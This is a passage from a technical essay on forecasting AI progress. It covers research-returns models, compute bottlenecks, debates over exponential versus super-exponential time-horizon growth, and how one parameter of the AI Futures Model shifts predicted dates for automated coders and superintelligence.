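All the estimates so far come from the shape of a capability trend. Some economists instead estimate how much faster software improves when more research goes into it, then work out what would happen if AI systems did the research. This method doesn't need a visible bend in the trend, but it requires measuring research effort as well as its results.

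### The Jones model

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research turns into better technology. Applied to AI software, and in suitable units, it is

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = R^{\lambda} S^{1-\beta}$$

Here $S$ is software efficiency, so doubling $S$ halves the computing power developers need for the same performance. $R$ is research effort, which can include researchers, the computing power for their experiments and AI systems that do research. Dividing by $S$ gives the growth rate of efficiency, $R^{\lambda}/S^{\beta}$.

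The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps. Doubling the effort doubles the pace at $\lambda = 1$ but raises it by only 41% at $\lambda = 0.5$, perhaps because teams duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder research gets as efficiency rises, and it is positive if researchers find the easy improvements first. At $\beta = 0.5$, a fourfold rise in efficiency halves the pace if effort stays the same.

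Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When $S$ doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so $R$ grows in proportion to $S$. The right-hand side becomes a constant times $S^{1+\lambda-\beta}$, which is the hyperbolic growth equation with

$$p = \lambda - \beta$$

The exponent is positive when the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ exceeds 1. Economists call $r$ the returns to research.

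This exponent describes what happens after AI takes over the research. Until then, effort depends mostly on hiring and chip purchases. If those grow at a steady rate, efficiency settles into exponential growth for any positive $\lambda$ and $\beta$, and a fit to the trend correctly gives an exponent of zero. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds more generally that feedback can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without self-amplifying feedback. Exponential growth so far therefore doesn't rule out explosive growth later.

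### Why steady growth hides the size of the exponent

Suppose efficiency triples every year while research effort doubles. Each year the extra effort multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda}$, and the extra difficulty divides it by $3^{\beta}$. The growth rate is constant, so $2^{\lambda} = 3^{\beta}$ and $r = \lambda/\beta = \ln 3/\ln 2$, or about 1.6. If effort had quadrupled each year, $r$ would be about 0.8.

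The record contains no other information about the two parameters. A $\lambda$ of 0.5 with a $\beta$ of 0.32 reproduces the record exactly, and so does a $\lambda$ of 1 with a $\beta$ of 0.63, but the exponent is 0.18 for the first pair and 0.37 for the second. The failure is structural, like the one with the café receipts.

Since $\lambda = r\beta$, the exponent can be written as

$$p = \beta(r - 1) = \lambda\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

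A record of steady growth can therefore give the sign of $p$ but not its size. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which uses the same equation, takes $\beta$ to be between 0.3 and 1. At $r = 1.6$, this puts $p$ between about 0.2 and 0.6. If AI took over the research while efficiency was tripling every year, the singularity would be about five years away if $p$ were 0.2 and about a year and a half away if $p$ were 0.6.

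The high end is doubtful because it requires $\lambda = 1.6$, which means that doubling the effort would triple the pace. Models of this kind usually cap $\lambda$ at 1. At $r = 1.6$, that cap limits $p$ to 0.37 and puts the singularity at least two and a half years away. At $r = 0.8$, $p$ is negative for any positive $\beta$.

Even the sign is uncertain, because estimates of software progress differ so much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists figures from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. Some cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, while others cover the whole training process. The table shows the $r$ each would imply.

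| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | $r$ if effort doubles yearly | $r$ if effort triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining, small models | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, largest models | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | Whole process | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | Whole process | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Both columns are plausible. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading developers grew two- to threefold a year and that the total stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. The right figure for $R$ depends on the relative weight of each input, and developers haven't published the spending data needed to calculate it.

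If some improvements work only in large models, part of the measured progress depended on developers using ever more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing once they outrun the available training compute, so capability stalls on a fixed stock of chips. An $r$ estimated while computing power was growing could therefore be too high for the scenario in which $p = \lambda - \beta$ applies.

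### What happens when inputs grow unevenly

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted the Jones model to several fields, with widely varying success. For the US economy, they compared productivity from 1948 to 2014 with an estimate of the number of researchers, and found a correlation of 0.974 between the two series. They derive a rule of thumb that a correlation of $\rho$ multiplies the effective sample size for separating $\lambda$ from $\beta$ by $1 - \rho^2$. This cuts 67 years of data to the equivalent of about three.

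The fit gave an $r$ of 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, assuming $\lambda$ was positive. The separate parameters were much less certain: $\lambda$ was 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, and $\beta$ was 5.42 with a standard error of 2.51. The data were even consistent with a $\lambda$ of zero, which would mean that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity.

Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, provided better data. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of its efficiency and measured effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. Testing varied unevenly, so its effect was easier to separate from that of growing difficulty. They estimated $\lambda$ at 0.39 and $\beta$ at 0.48, with standard errors of 0.08 and 0.07. Their estimate of the ratio $r$ was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

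These figures give an exponent of −0.08. If the errors in $r$ and $\beta$ are independent, its standard error is about 0.07, similar to that of the best trend fits considered earlier. With a exponent of −0.08, progress in chess software would slow slightly even if research effort kept pace with efficiency, but zero is only a little over one standard error away.

Dividing the average growth rates, 55% a year for efficiency and 23% for testing, would have given an $r$ of 2.4. That is almost three times the fitted value, which is below 1. This shortcut is exact only when both series grow steadily, which is also when the data can't separate $\lambda$ from $\beta$. Data with uneven growth can separate them, but then the analyst has to fit the full model.

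The Stockfish result has weaknesses. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network for judging positions, and efficiency jumped. Erdil and colleagues used a model that allows for such jumps, then checked it by fitting the first 80% of the data, a split they chose so that the jump fell in the first part, and predicting the rest. Including research effort made the later data about 16 times as probable, which is only modest evidence that effort matters. Effort may also respond to progress, since people may run more tests when the engine looks promising. Erdil and colleagues looked for something that changed effort without otherwise affecting progress, but found nothing suitable.

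The estimates for four other software fields each used only one average rate of progress, combined with broad priors. In computer vision, the 90% interval for $r$ narrowed from 0.03–37.5 to 0.8–2.4. The interval for $\beta$ narrowed only to 0.2–4.1, so the data mainly constrained the ratio $r$. Median estimates of $r$ ranged from 1.1 for linear programming to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These results also depend on measuring research effort by the number of people who published papers in each field.

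### Whether computing power limits AI researchers

An AI developer with a million automated researchers would still need chips to run their experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck, research effort doesn't grow in proportion to $S$, and $p$ is lower than $\lambda - \beta$.

How much lower depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. At an elasticity of 2, a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of computing leads firms to use about 20% more computing per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions for explosive growth in each case, which translate into the exponents below. Here $\kappa$ is the weight of computing power in research, and the last column uses $\lambda = 0.8$,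 $\beta = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 0.5$.

| Elasticity of substitution | Long-run exponent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | $\lambda - \beta$ | 0.3 |
| Exactly 1 | $(1-\kappa)\lambda - \beta$ | −0.1 |
| Below 1 | $-\beta$ | −0.5 |

When the inputs are complements, extra researchers eventually contribute nothing, and growth then depends on how the difficulty of research changes. It could explode only if $\beta$ were negative, meaning that ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

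The elasticity estimate uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the firms used much more of it per employee. The size of that response gives an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1.

The answer reversed when Whitfill and Wu counted experiments instead of raw computing power. Testing a model close to the largest in use takes more computing power every year because those models keep growing. Measured this way, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that neither input can replace the other at all.

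The available data aren't enough to tell which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimates would be the same if the true share were a different constant, but both could be wrong if it changed over time. The version with experiments is especially vulnerable to this error because a fixed share means the number of experiments a firm could run never changed.

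### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

AI systems do only part of the research today, so $R$ rises less than proportionally with $S$. Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether progress could already keep accelerating without growth in staff or computing power. Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the returns to research $r$, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to software efficiency.

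They set $r$ at 1, assuming that efficiency and effort both triple each year. They measured capability with Epoch AI's ECI, which rises by about 6.5 points when the computing power used in training grows by a factor of $e$, or about 4.5 points per doubling. They also assumed that better software has the same effect as more computing power. The feedback then sustains itself if each extra ECI point raises research effort by at least $1/6.5$, or about 15%.

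Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which is a gain of 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineers' work is only one part of research effort.

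But the conclusion that feedback is still too weak depends on the chosen $r$. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, $r$ is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. Research effort is also probably becoming more responsive to capability as AI becomes more useful. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

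Such an acceleration might also be brief. Suppose two parts of training each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated that part's use of computing power, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. The exponent would be positive for a while and then fall.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI taking over more and more research tasks. In this model, growth explodes only if AI learns new tasks fast enough that the remaining human work doesn't hold research back, and also becomes cheaper to run fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research. Each requirement has its own returns ratio, which must exceed 1.

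Tadepalli estimated how fast AI learns new tasks by combining METR's time-horizon trend with the distribution of task lengths in METR's suite. Under his central estimates, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. This gives a ratio of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The ratio for running costs, which corresponds to $r$, is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations, but he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion.

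His result is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that feedback is still too weak, because he studies the long run, when little human work remains. But it doesn't determine the size of the exponent. Tadepalli points out that steady growth rates determine only ratios of his model's parameters, so two simulations with the same $r$ could accelerate at very different speeds.

Even an exact measurement of the time horizon's growth rate would remove almost none of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his simulations, while learning the exact rate at which AI becomes cheaper to run would remove 45% of it.

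An exponent estimated for software efficiency has to be rescaled before it is applied to the time horizon. If efficiency $S$ has exponent $p$ and the horizon is proportional to $S^k$, the horizon's exponent is $p/k$. The value of $k$ seems to be close to 1, since a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points and a doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 4. Tadepalli's central figures also imply a $k$ of about 1. But if efficiency grows tenfold a year, the same horizon growth implies a $k$ of about 0.4, and an exponent of 0.2 for efficiency would become about 0.5 for the horizon.

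### What would separate the parameters

A sudden change in research effort would reveal $\lambda$. Suppose an outside shock halves the effort at all AI developers. Efficiency can't change overnight, so its growth rate falls by a factor of $2^{\lambda}$. If efficiency had been tripling every year, after the shock it would at first grow 2.2-fold a year at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 1.7-fold at $\lambda = 1$, the two values of $\lambda$ that fitted the steady record equally well.

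Holding effort constant for several years would reveal $\beta$. Each doubling of efficiency would then reduce the growth rate by 20% at $\beta = 0.32$ and by 35% at $\beta = 0.63$.

A complete pause in research would be less useful for estimating $\lambda$ than a partial cut. Progress stops during the pause for any positive $\lambda$, and if research resumes with the same effort as before, progress resumes at the same pace whatever $\lambda$ is. But if developers keep buying chips during the pause, they restart with more effort and the same software, and the change in pace gives $\lambda$.

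The shock must have nothing to do with how well research is going, as with a chip shortage caused by an earthquake. If a company cuts research because it has run out of good ideas, its progress would have slowed anyway, and the estimate of $\lambda$ would be too large. A chip shortage reduces computing power but not the number of researchers, so comparing its effect with that of a hiring freeze would help show whether the two are substitutes.

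Developers could create this variation themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and experimental computing power, or running the experiment more cheaply with AI labour. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Doubling both should raise the pace by a factor of $2^{\lambda}$. Experiments on single teams would miss duplication between teams, though, so they could overestimate $\lambda$ for the whole industry.

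If $\lambda$ were known, we could calculate $\beta$, and so $p$, from the historical ratio $r$. But we would need a much more precise estimate of $r$ than we have now. Even if experiments showed that $\lambda$ was exactly 0.6, Tadepalli's interval for $r$ would still allow any exponent from −0.73 to 0.36.

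## The Hilton and Lifland exchange: choosing a curve by argument

Neither capability trends nor research inputs have given a precise exponent, but forecasters still have to choose a curve. In 2025 Lifland discussed the choice with Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit. They largely agreed that METR's measurements don't strongly favour either an exponential or a super-exponential curve, but they chose different curves.

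### A 5% limit on the super-exponential fit

Hilton argued that it is unreasonable to give more than about 5% weight to a super-exponential curve fitted to METR's 50% time horizons. He objects to measuring how quickly the doubling times have been getting shorter and assuming that they will keep shortening in the same way. He still thinks growth is fairly likely to become super-exponential once AI speeds up AI research, and he accepts that growth could be faster in the next few years than in the last few.

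Hilton would use an exponential with wide error bars on its slope, and match the length of the data to the length of the forecast. A one-year forecast should use models from the past year, and a five-year forecast should use models from the past five years. This makes sense if growth fluctuates around a stable long-run rate, and Hilton sees the recent rise as one of those fluctuations. If the rate rose permanently in 2024, the five-year forecast will underestimate growth.

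Taken literally, the rule implies almost no growth in the third year if we use METR's January 2026 doubling times. A two-year forecast uses the 89 days estimated from models since 2024, and the horizon grows about 300-fold. A three-year forecast uses the 131 days estimated from models since 2023, and the horizon grows about 330-fold. Hilton says that gradually reducing the weight of older data would be better than cutting them off. Gradual weighting would smooth out this effect.

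Hilton's 5% can't come from the fits alone, because the exponential and the hyperbola did almost equally well on METR's scale. To move a forecaster from even odds to 5%, the data would have to be 19 times as probable under the exponential. Hilton also argues that so many things affect time horizons that a temporary change of pace is more likely than a lasting one. Both his low figure and Lifland's higher one therefore depend on a view of how AI progress works.

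### Twice the horizon, twice the compute

Part of that view is that training an AI on tasks twice as long should take about twice as much computing power. An AI that learns by trial and error needs to find out whether its actions worked, and doubling the length of tasks halves the number of results it gets from the same amount of practice. Computing power and algorithmic efficiency have both grown exponentially, so the horizon should too.

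Some evidence comes from Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*. They trained small neural networks to label handwritten digits, with an immediate reward for each correct label. To imitate longer tasks, they made the training algorithm credit each reward to earlier labels as well, over an effective span of $h$ steps, from 1 to 256. Crediting labels that had nothing to do with the reward makes each training update noisier. They calculated the variance of the updates as approximately

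$$\Sigma + \Pi\left(h + \frac{1}{h} - 2\right)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the noise in the task itself and $\Pi$ sets the noise from misplaced credit, which disappears at $h = 1$. Doubling the number of samples in each update cancels a doubling of the variance. The number of samples needed should therefore be close to $A + Bh$, a straight line that doesn't start at zero. In the experiments, the number of digits a network needed to reach 99% accuracy followed such a line closely, though less well for short spans and larger networks.

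Doubling $h$ doubles the cost only when $h$ is large enough for $A$ not to matter. Before that, it costs less than double. For a network of fixed size whose computing power grows at a rate $g$, the span grows at

$$g\left(1 + \frac{A}{Bh}\right)$$

which falls towards $g$ as $h$ rises. Growth in this model slows down until it is exponential, the opposite of what a super-exponential forecast needs.

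The experiment is far simpler than METR's tasks. One label never affects the next digit, and the network never has to explore. The span $h$ also measures how much an AI does before it gets feedback, whereas METR's horizon measures how long people take. Hilton later wrote that his argument needs the two to grow together, and he called that step speculative.

In 2026 Hilton raised a possible counterexample from mathematics. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, had estimated that the problems AI could solve in successive years took human mathematicians five seconds, one minute, ten minutes and 100 minutes. Brown extended this trend and guessed that AI might solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in 2028. By Brown's account, AI solved one much sooner. Hilton wrote that a careful study confirming such a break from the trend would be substantial evidence against his argument.

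One solved problem is weak evidence, though, because people hear about successes but not about problems of similar difficulty that AI failed to solve. Brown's dates are also imprecise. A commenter redated the milestones using a success rate of about 83%, which put the one-minute problems in September 2024, the ten-minute problems in December 2024 and the 100-minute problems in July 2025. On those dates, the first tenfold gain took three months and the second took seven, so progress slowed.

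### The meta-skills argument

Lifland agreed with most of what Hilton wrote about the data. He gave the super-exponential fit slightly more weight, but didn't think the difference was worth arguing about. In AI 2027, he had put a 45% probability on super-exponential growth, mainly for conceptual reasons, and he was considering a higher figure. Hilton expects every doubling of the horizon to require about the same proportional increase in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Lifland expects later doublings to require a smaller one. He found it extremely unintuitive that going from one million years to ten million should take the same proportional increase as going from one hour to ten.

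His intuition comes from an argument about "meta-skills" in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*. People divide long projects into stages and use the same few general abilities throughout, such as planning and learning new skills. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, spent twenty years building Facebook without needing a special skill for twenty-year projects. On this view, an AI needs more new skills to go from one-second tasks to one-day tasks than from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks, though each step is 16 to 17 doublings in length.

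Kokotajlo had made a similar argument when METR first published its results. Of the skills AI lacks, he expects many to start mattering on short tasks, few on tasks of several months and almost none beyond a few years. If AI gains skills at a constant rate, later doublings of the task length it can handle require fewer new skills and so take less time.

The resulting curve depends on how quickly the number of new skills falls. If each doubling needs 10% fewer than the one before, the horizon follows the 10% rule. But if the second doubling needs half as many as the first, the third needs a third as many as the first, and so on, the doubling times sum to infinity and there is no singularity. Nobody has listed the new skills each doubling needs, so there is no way to tell which pattern is closer to the truth.

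Hilton doubts that there are skills that work for projects of any length. He argues that a project of ten million person-years may be harder than ten projects of one million, because someone has to combine ten very intricate parts. He also applies the argument for such skills to chess, where it implies that a program that has mastered tactics should need fewer new skills to go from a rating of 3400 to 3500 than from 2400 to 2500. He says that progress in chess hasn't followed this pattern.

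Lifland replied that a chess rating of 3400 is far above the best human players, who are rated around 2800, while his forecast is about reaching the level of top humans. He considers an AI that can do million-year tasks to be roughly at that level, and one that can do ten-million-year tasks only very slightly better. He compares this improvement to a chess rating rising from 2799.99 to 2799.991. His reply answers the analogy only if million-year tasks are that close to the human level, and he and Hilton disagree about whether they are.

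Chess can support either of them, depending on how skill is measured. Another commenter suggested rating chess programs by how long a grandmaster would have to think about each move to beat them. That time would have risen steadily and then become infinite soon after programs overtook the best players, even though the programs' quality of play showed no jump. METR's horizon also measures human time, so it could rise sharply even if AI's underlying ability grew as steadily as that of chess programs.

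A different account of why AI fails at long tasks favours Hilton. If an AI makes irrecoverable mistakes at random, at a rate of $q$ per hour of task length, its 50% horizon is $\ln 2/q$. Every doubling then requires halving the rate of mistakes, whether from one hour to two or from one century to two. METR's tasks test both skill and consistency. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, while an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast. The longer task has more steps, and the steps are harder.

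### Whether a horizon can be infinite

Forecasters also argue for acceleration by considering where the trend must end. Kwa and colleagues argued that an AI able to do every task people can do would have an infinite horizon, so growth must become super-exponential before such an AI exists.

This depends on how success is defined. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged that METR scores AIs on their absolute success rate, so an AI's horizon can be finite even if it beats people at tasks of every length. Hilton objected that infinite horizons assume perfect reliability. An AI that succeeds at 99% of million-year tasks has only a 90% chance of completing ten of them in a row. At that rate of failure, its 50% horizon would be about 69 million years.

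Such a horizon is enormous, but the trend could reach it without accelerating. It is about 33 doublings above 16 hours of working time, which would take 11 years at four months per doubling. The argument for a bend in the trend therefore holds only if the horizon is truly infinite or there is a reason to expect such an AI sooner.

Lifland said this was his main reason for doubting there would be a singularity. Still, he found it hard to believe that an AI at the limits of intelligence would almost always fail at tasks above some length. He tentatively thought horizons could become infinite on an ideal set of tasks with no bugs or ambiguities. If success means doing better than people, the horizon becomes infinite by definition, but that measure is very sensitive to which people are chosen for comparison.

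A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that superhuman AI doesn't need an infinite horizon. A software engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career programming does ten years of programming, so an AI that reliably completes ten-year tasks would already exceed what one person can do.

METR times only successful attempts, which strengthens this point. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but most mathematicians given seven years would have failed. An AI that completed half of all "seven-year" tasks might therefore already be far better than the best humans. METR also warns that very long horizons are poorly defined. None of its tasks involves working with another person, so a three-year horizon could mean doing a three-year project alone or with regular feedback from a manager.

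Kokotajlo answered the physicist with a toy model. Suppose a person's performance after working for a time $t$ is $u + vt$, and an AI's is $U + Vt$. The AI starts ahead ($U > u$) but improves more slowly as it spends more time on the task ($V < v$). The person catches up at

$$H = \frac{U - u}{v - V}$$

which is the AI's horizon. It goes to infinity as $V$ rises to $v$, although nothing about the AI itself is infinite.

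The exponent in this model depends on how the gap $v - V$ closes. If the numerator is constant and the gap shrinks by the same amount each year, the horizon follows a hyperbola with $p = 1$, and each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the gap shrinks by the same percentage each year, the horizon grows exponentially and never becomes infinite. The physicist doubted that performance rises linearly with time. Kokotajlo agreed that it levels off, but said his model gave the same qualitative result with curves that level off. He also accepted that a forecaster could reasonably keep the exponential and lower the horizon that superhuman coding requires.

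The infinite-horizon argument becomes circular when a forecaster uses it to predict when an AI with an infinite horizon will arrive. Growth has to become super-exponential before such an AI exists, but this is equally a reason to expect no such AI if growth stays exponential. To conclude that growth will become super-exponential soon, the forecaster must already believe that the AI is coming soon.

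A commenter on METR's original results pointed out that the argument could even lengthen a forecast. Someone who thought a long finite horizon was enough for human-level AI would now have to wait for an infinite one. After that discussion, Kokotajlo said he was less convinced by the argument from the definition and more interested in the one about skills.

### When the trend bends, and how sharply

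Suppose growth does become super-exponential. The table shows how many months it takes to reach three horizons, starting from a 16-hour horizon and a four-month doubling time.

| Path of the doubling time | One working month | Ten working years | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% shorter each time, from now | 11 | 18 | 20 |
| 10% shorter each time, from now | 12 | 26 | 40 |
| 5% shorter each time, from now | 13 | 33 | 80 |
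| Constant up to one working month, then 10% shorter each time | 14 | 34 | 54 |
| Constant up to ten working years, then 10% shorter each time | 14 | 41 | 81 |
| Constant throughout | 14 | 41 | never |

The first five paths all satisfy the infinite-horizon argument, but their singularities are between 20 and 81 months away. The last three are identical until the horizon reaches one working month, so no measurement before then could distinguish them.

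The fourth path is close to the view in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). In that view, super-exponential growth will eventually matter a lot, but probably not before AI has a one-month horizon at 80% reliability. One reason is that full generality in people seems to begin with tasks of a few months, rather than a day or a week. Lifland's May 2025 revision also allowed for a delayed start, but he told Hilton that this seemed ad hoc and that he might remove it.

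Hilton's wide error bars on the slope could cover some of the difference between the curves. A constant doubling time of 78 days, slightly shorter than METR's 89-day estimate for models since 2024, would also reach ten working years in 26 months. The forecast also depends on the horizon required for superhuman coding. If one working month is enough, exponential growth would get there in 14 months, sooner than any path in the table reaches ten working years.

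The arguments give no more guidance on how much shorter each doubling should be than the last. Kokotajlo offered 10% only as an example in his comment on METR's results. One of METR's authors replied that he basically agreed with the reasoning, but that the team had left such a forecast out of its paper because it would depend heavily on priors. His example was the choice between 10% and 20%. In the table, going from 10% to 20% moves the singularity from 40 months away to 20.

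## The AI Futures Model: how far the dates move with one parameter

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 simulation with a new one, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model's first milestone is an automated coder, an AI that can do all of a leading developer's coding. Its last is superintelligence, an AI that is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model has 33 parameters, which anyone can change on a public website. Changing one of them, the doubling difficulty growth factor $d$, can move the predicted dates of both milestones by more than a decade.

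### What the time horizon does in the model

The model's main measure of AI progress is effective compute, $E$. The software-efficiency component of $E$ follows the research-input equation described earlier, and AI systems add to the research effort as they improve.

The AI Futures Model uses the time horizon only to set how much effective compute an automated coder needs. One of the developers explained the steps in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model first simulates how fast effective compute would have grown with only human researchers, and uses the result to convert METR's trend of horizon against date into a trend of horizon against effective compute. It then extends this trend until the horizon is as long as the forecaster thinks an automated coder requires, and uses the effective compute at that point as the requirement.

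A separate curve gives the share of coding tasks that AI can automate at each level of effective compute. It reaches 100% at the level just found, and it has to match an estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today. Lowering that level therefore makes the automated coder arrive sooner and also makes AI more useful to researchers before then.

The factor $d$ sets how the effective compute needed for each doubling of the horizon changes. If the next doubling requires $\ln E$ to rise by $g$, the one after requires a rise of $gd$, then $gd^2$, and so on. For $n$ doublings the total is

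$$\ln\frac{E}{E_0} = g\,\frac{1-d^n}{1-d}$$

or simply $gn$ when $d = 1$. With $d$ below 1, the total can never exceed $g/(1-d)$, so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite level of effective compute. This is the sum behind the 10% rule in AI 2027, with the logarithm of effective compute in place of time.

### Why $d$ is not a shrink rate

A shrink rate $\alpha$ compares the lengths of successive doublings in calendar time. The two measures agree, with $\alpha = 1 - d$, only if effective compute grows at a steady rate. If its growth rate is $v_1$ during one doubling and $v_2$ during the next, then

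$$1 - \alpha = d\,\frac{v_1}{v_2}$$

When $d = 0.92$ and effective compute grows steadily, each doubling of the time horizon takes 8% less time than the last. If AI assistance raises the growth rate by 10% from one doubling to the next, each takes 16% less time. If limited chip production lowers the growth rate by 8% per doubling, the doubling time stays constant and METR's plot shows a straight line.

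Even a perfect measurement of $\alpha$ would not be enough to find $d$, because a forecaster would also need to know how fast effective compute was growing. Nobody can measure that growth independently of capability. Software efficiency is the reduction in the training compute needed to reach the same capability, so effective compute has no definition until someone chooses a measure of capability, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) points out.

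The same update, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead, corrects an error of this kind. The original model assumed that effective compute was growing at the rate human researchers alone would have achieved. As AI began to help, the model underestimated the growth behind the recent rise in horizons. Each doubling of the horizon therefore seemed to require less growth in effective compute than it did, and the model predicted an earlier date for the automated coder.

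### How $d$ interacts with the required horizon

Suppose the best AI has a horizon of two hours at 80% success, the next doubling takes four months, and effective compute grows steadily. Reaching a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) takes 10 doublings, three years takes 11.6, and 125 years takes 16.9. Kokotajlo and Lifland used three years and 125 years as their requirements in December 2025. Every doubling takes four months at $d = 1$, while at $d = 0.92$ successive doublings take 4 months, 3.7, 3.4 and so on. The table gives the totals in months.

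| Required horizon | Doublings | $d = 0.85$ | $d = 0.92$ | $d = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 10.0 | 21 | 28 | 40 |
| 3 working years | 11.6 | 23 | 31 | 46 |
| 125 working years | 16.9 | 25 | 38 | 68 |
| Infinite | – | 27 | 50 | never |

The automated coder's arrival date depends more on $d$ when the required time horizon is longer. Raising $d$ from 0.92 to 1 delays the automated coder by 12 months if it needs a one-year horizon, but by 30 months if it needs a 125-year horizon.

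These delays are still much shorter than the ones people have found with the full model. One reason is that growth in computing power slows in the full model. Suppose the growth rate of effective compute halves after three years. At $d = 0.92$, an AI reaches the 125-year horizon after 40 months, because most of the progress comes before the slowdown. At $d = 1$ it takes 99 months, because nearly half of the doublings come after it. The slowdown therefore doubles the gap between the two dates to about five years.

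The required effective compute differs even more than the dates. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, reaching a 125-year horizon requires about 3,200 times today's level at $d = 0.92$ and about 2 million times at $d = 1$.

### How far the dates move

The people who published sensitivity figures started from different settings. The website's defaults were at first Lifland's values, and they changed to Kokotajlo's around the time *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) came out.

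| Source | Other settings | $d$ | Automated coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A website user | Default, probably Lifland's | 0.92 | – | July 2034 |
| The same user | The same | 1 | – | after 2045 |
| The same user | Hand-picked for a 2027 scenario | 0.85 | – | December 2027 |
| The same user | The same | 1 | – | November 2034 |
| A developer of the model | Default at launch | 0.99 | January 2040 | March 2044 |
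| Another website user | Default | 1 | 2042 | – |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | His own | below 1 | 2029 | – |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | His own | 1 | 2034 | – |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | His own, with a four-month doubling time | 1 | 2030 | – |
| Kokotajlo, later comment | His own | 1 | 2035 | – |
| Kwa at METR | Not given | varied | 2028 to 2050 | – |

In a later note, Kwa gave the end of his range as 2049 instead of 2050 and attributed the late date to $d = 1$. Forecasts that assume exponential growth ($d = 1$) therefore run from 2030 to about 2050, depending on the other settings.

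With steady growth in effective compute, $d = 0.92$ corresponds to a growth exponent of 0.12, and $d = 0.85$ to 0.23. In the earlier example of 15 models over six years, the standard error of $p$ was 0.068, even with independent errors. A record like that could not reliably distinguish $d = 0.92$ from $d = 1$, although the choice between them moves the forecast date of superintelligence by more than a decade.

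Other parameters can have the same effect as $d$. The developer who had set $d$ to 0.99 restored it to its original value and instead lengthened the current doubling time to 9.5 months. The automated coder then arrived in December 2039 and superintelligence in February 2044, each within a month of the dates in the first test. The developer ran this comparison because Kwa had noticed that $d$ also changed the time between the two milestones, from 2.7 years at $d = 0.90$ to over four years at $d = 1$. The gap probably widens because a later automated coder arrives when computing power is growing more slowly, so the next stage takes longer too.

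### How the authors chose $d$

In the AI Futures Model, the preference for a $d$ below 1 is based on the infinite-horizon argument. Lifland set his value somewhat higher than he otherwise would have, partly because training data for very long tasks may be hard to create.

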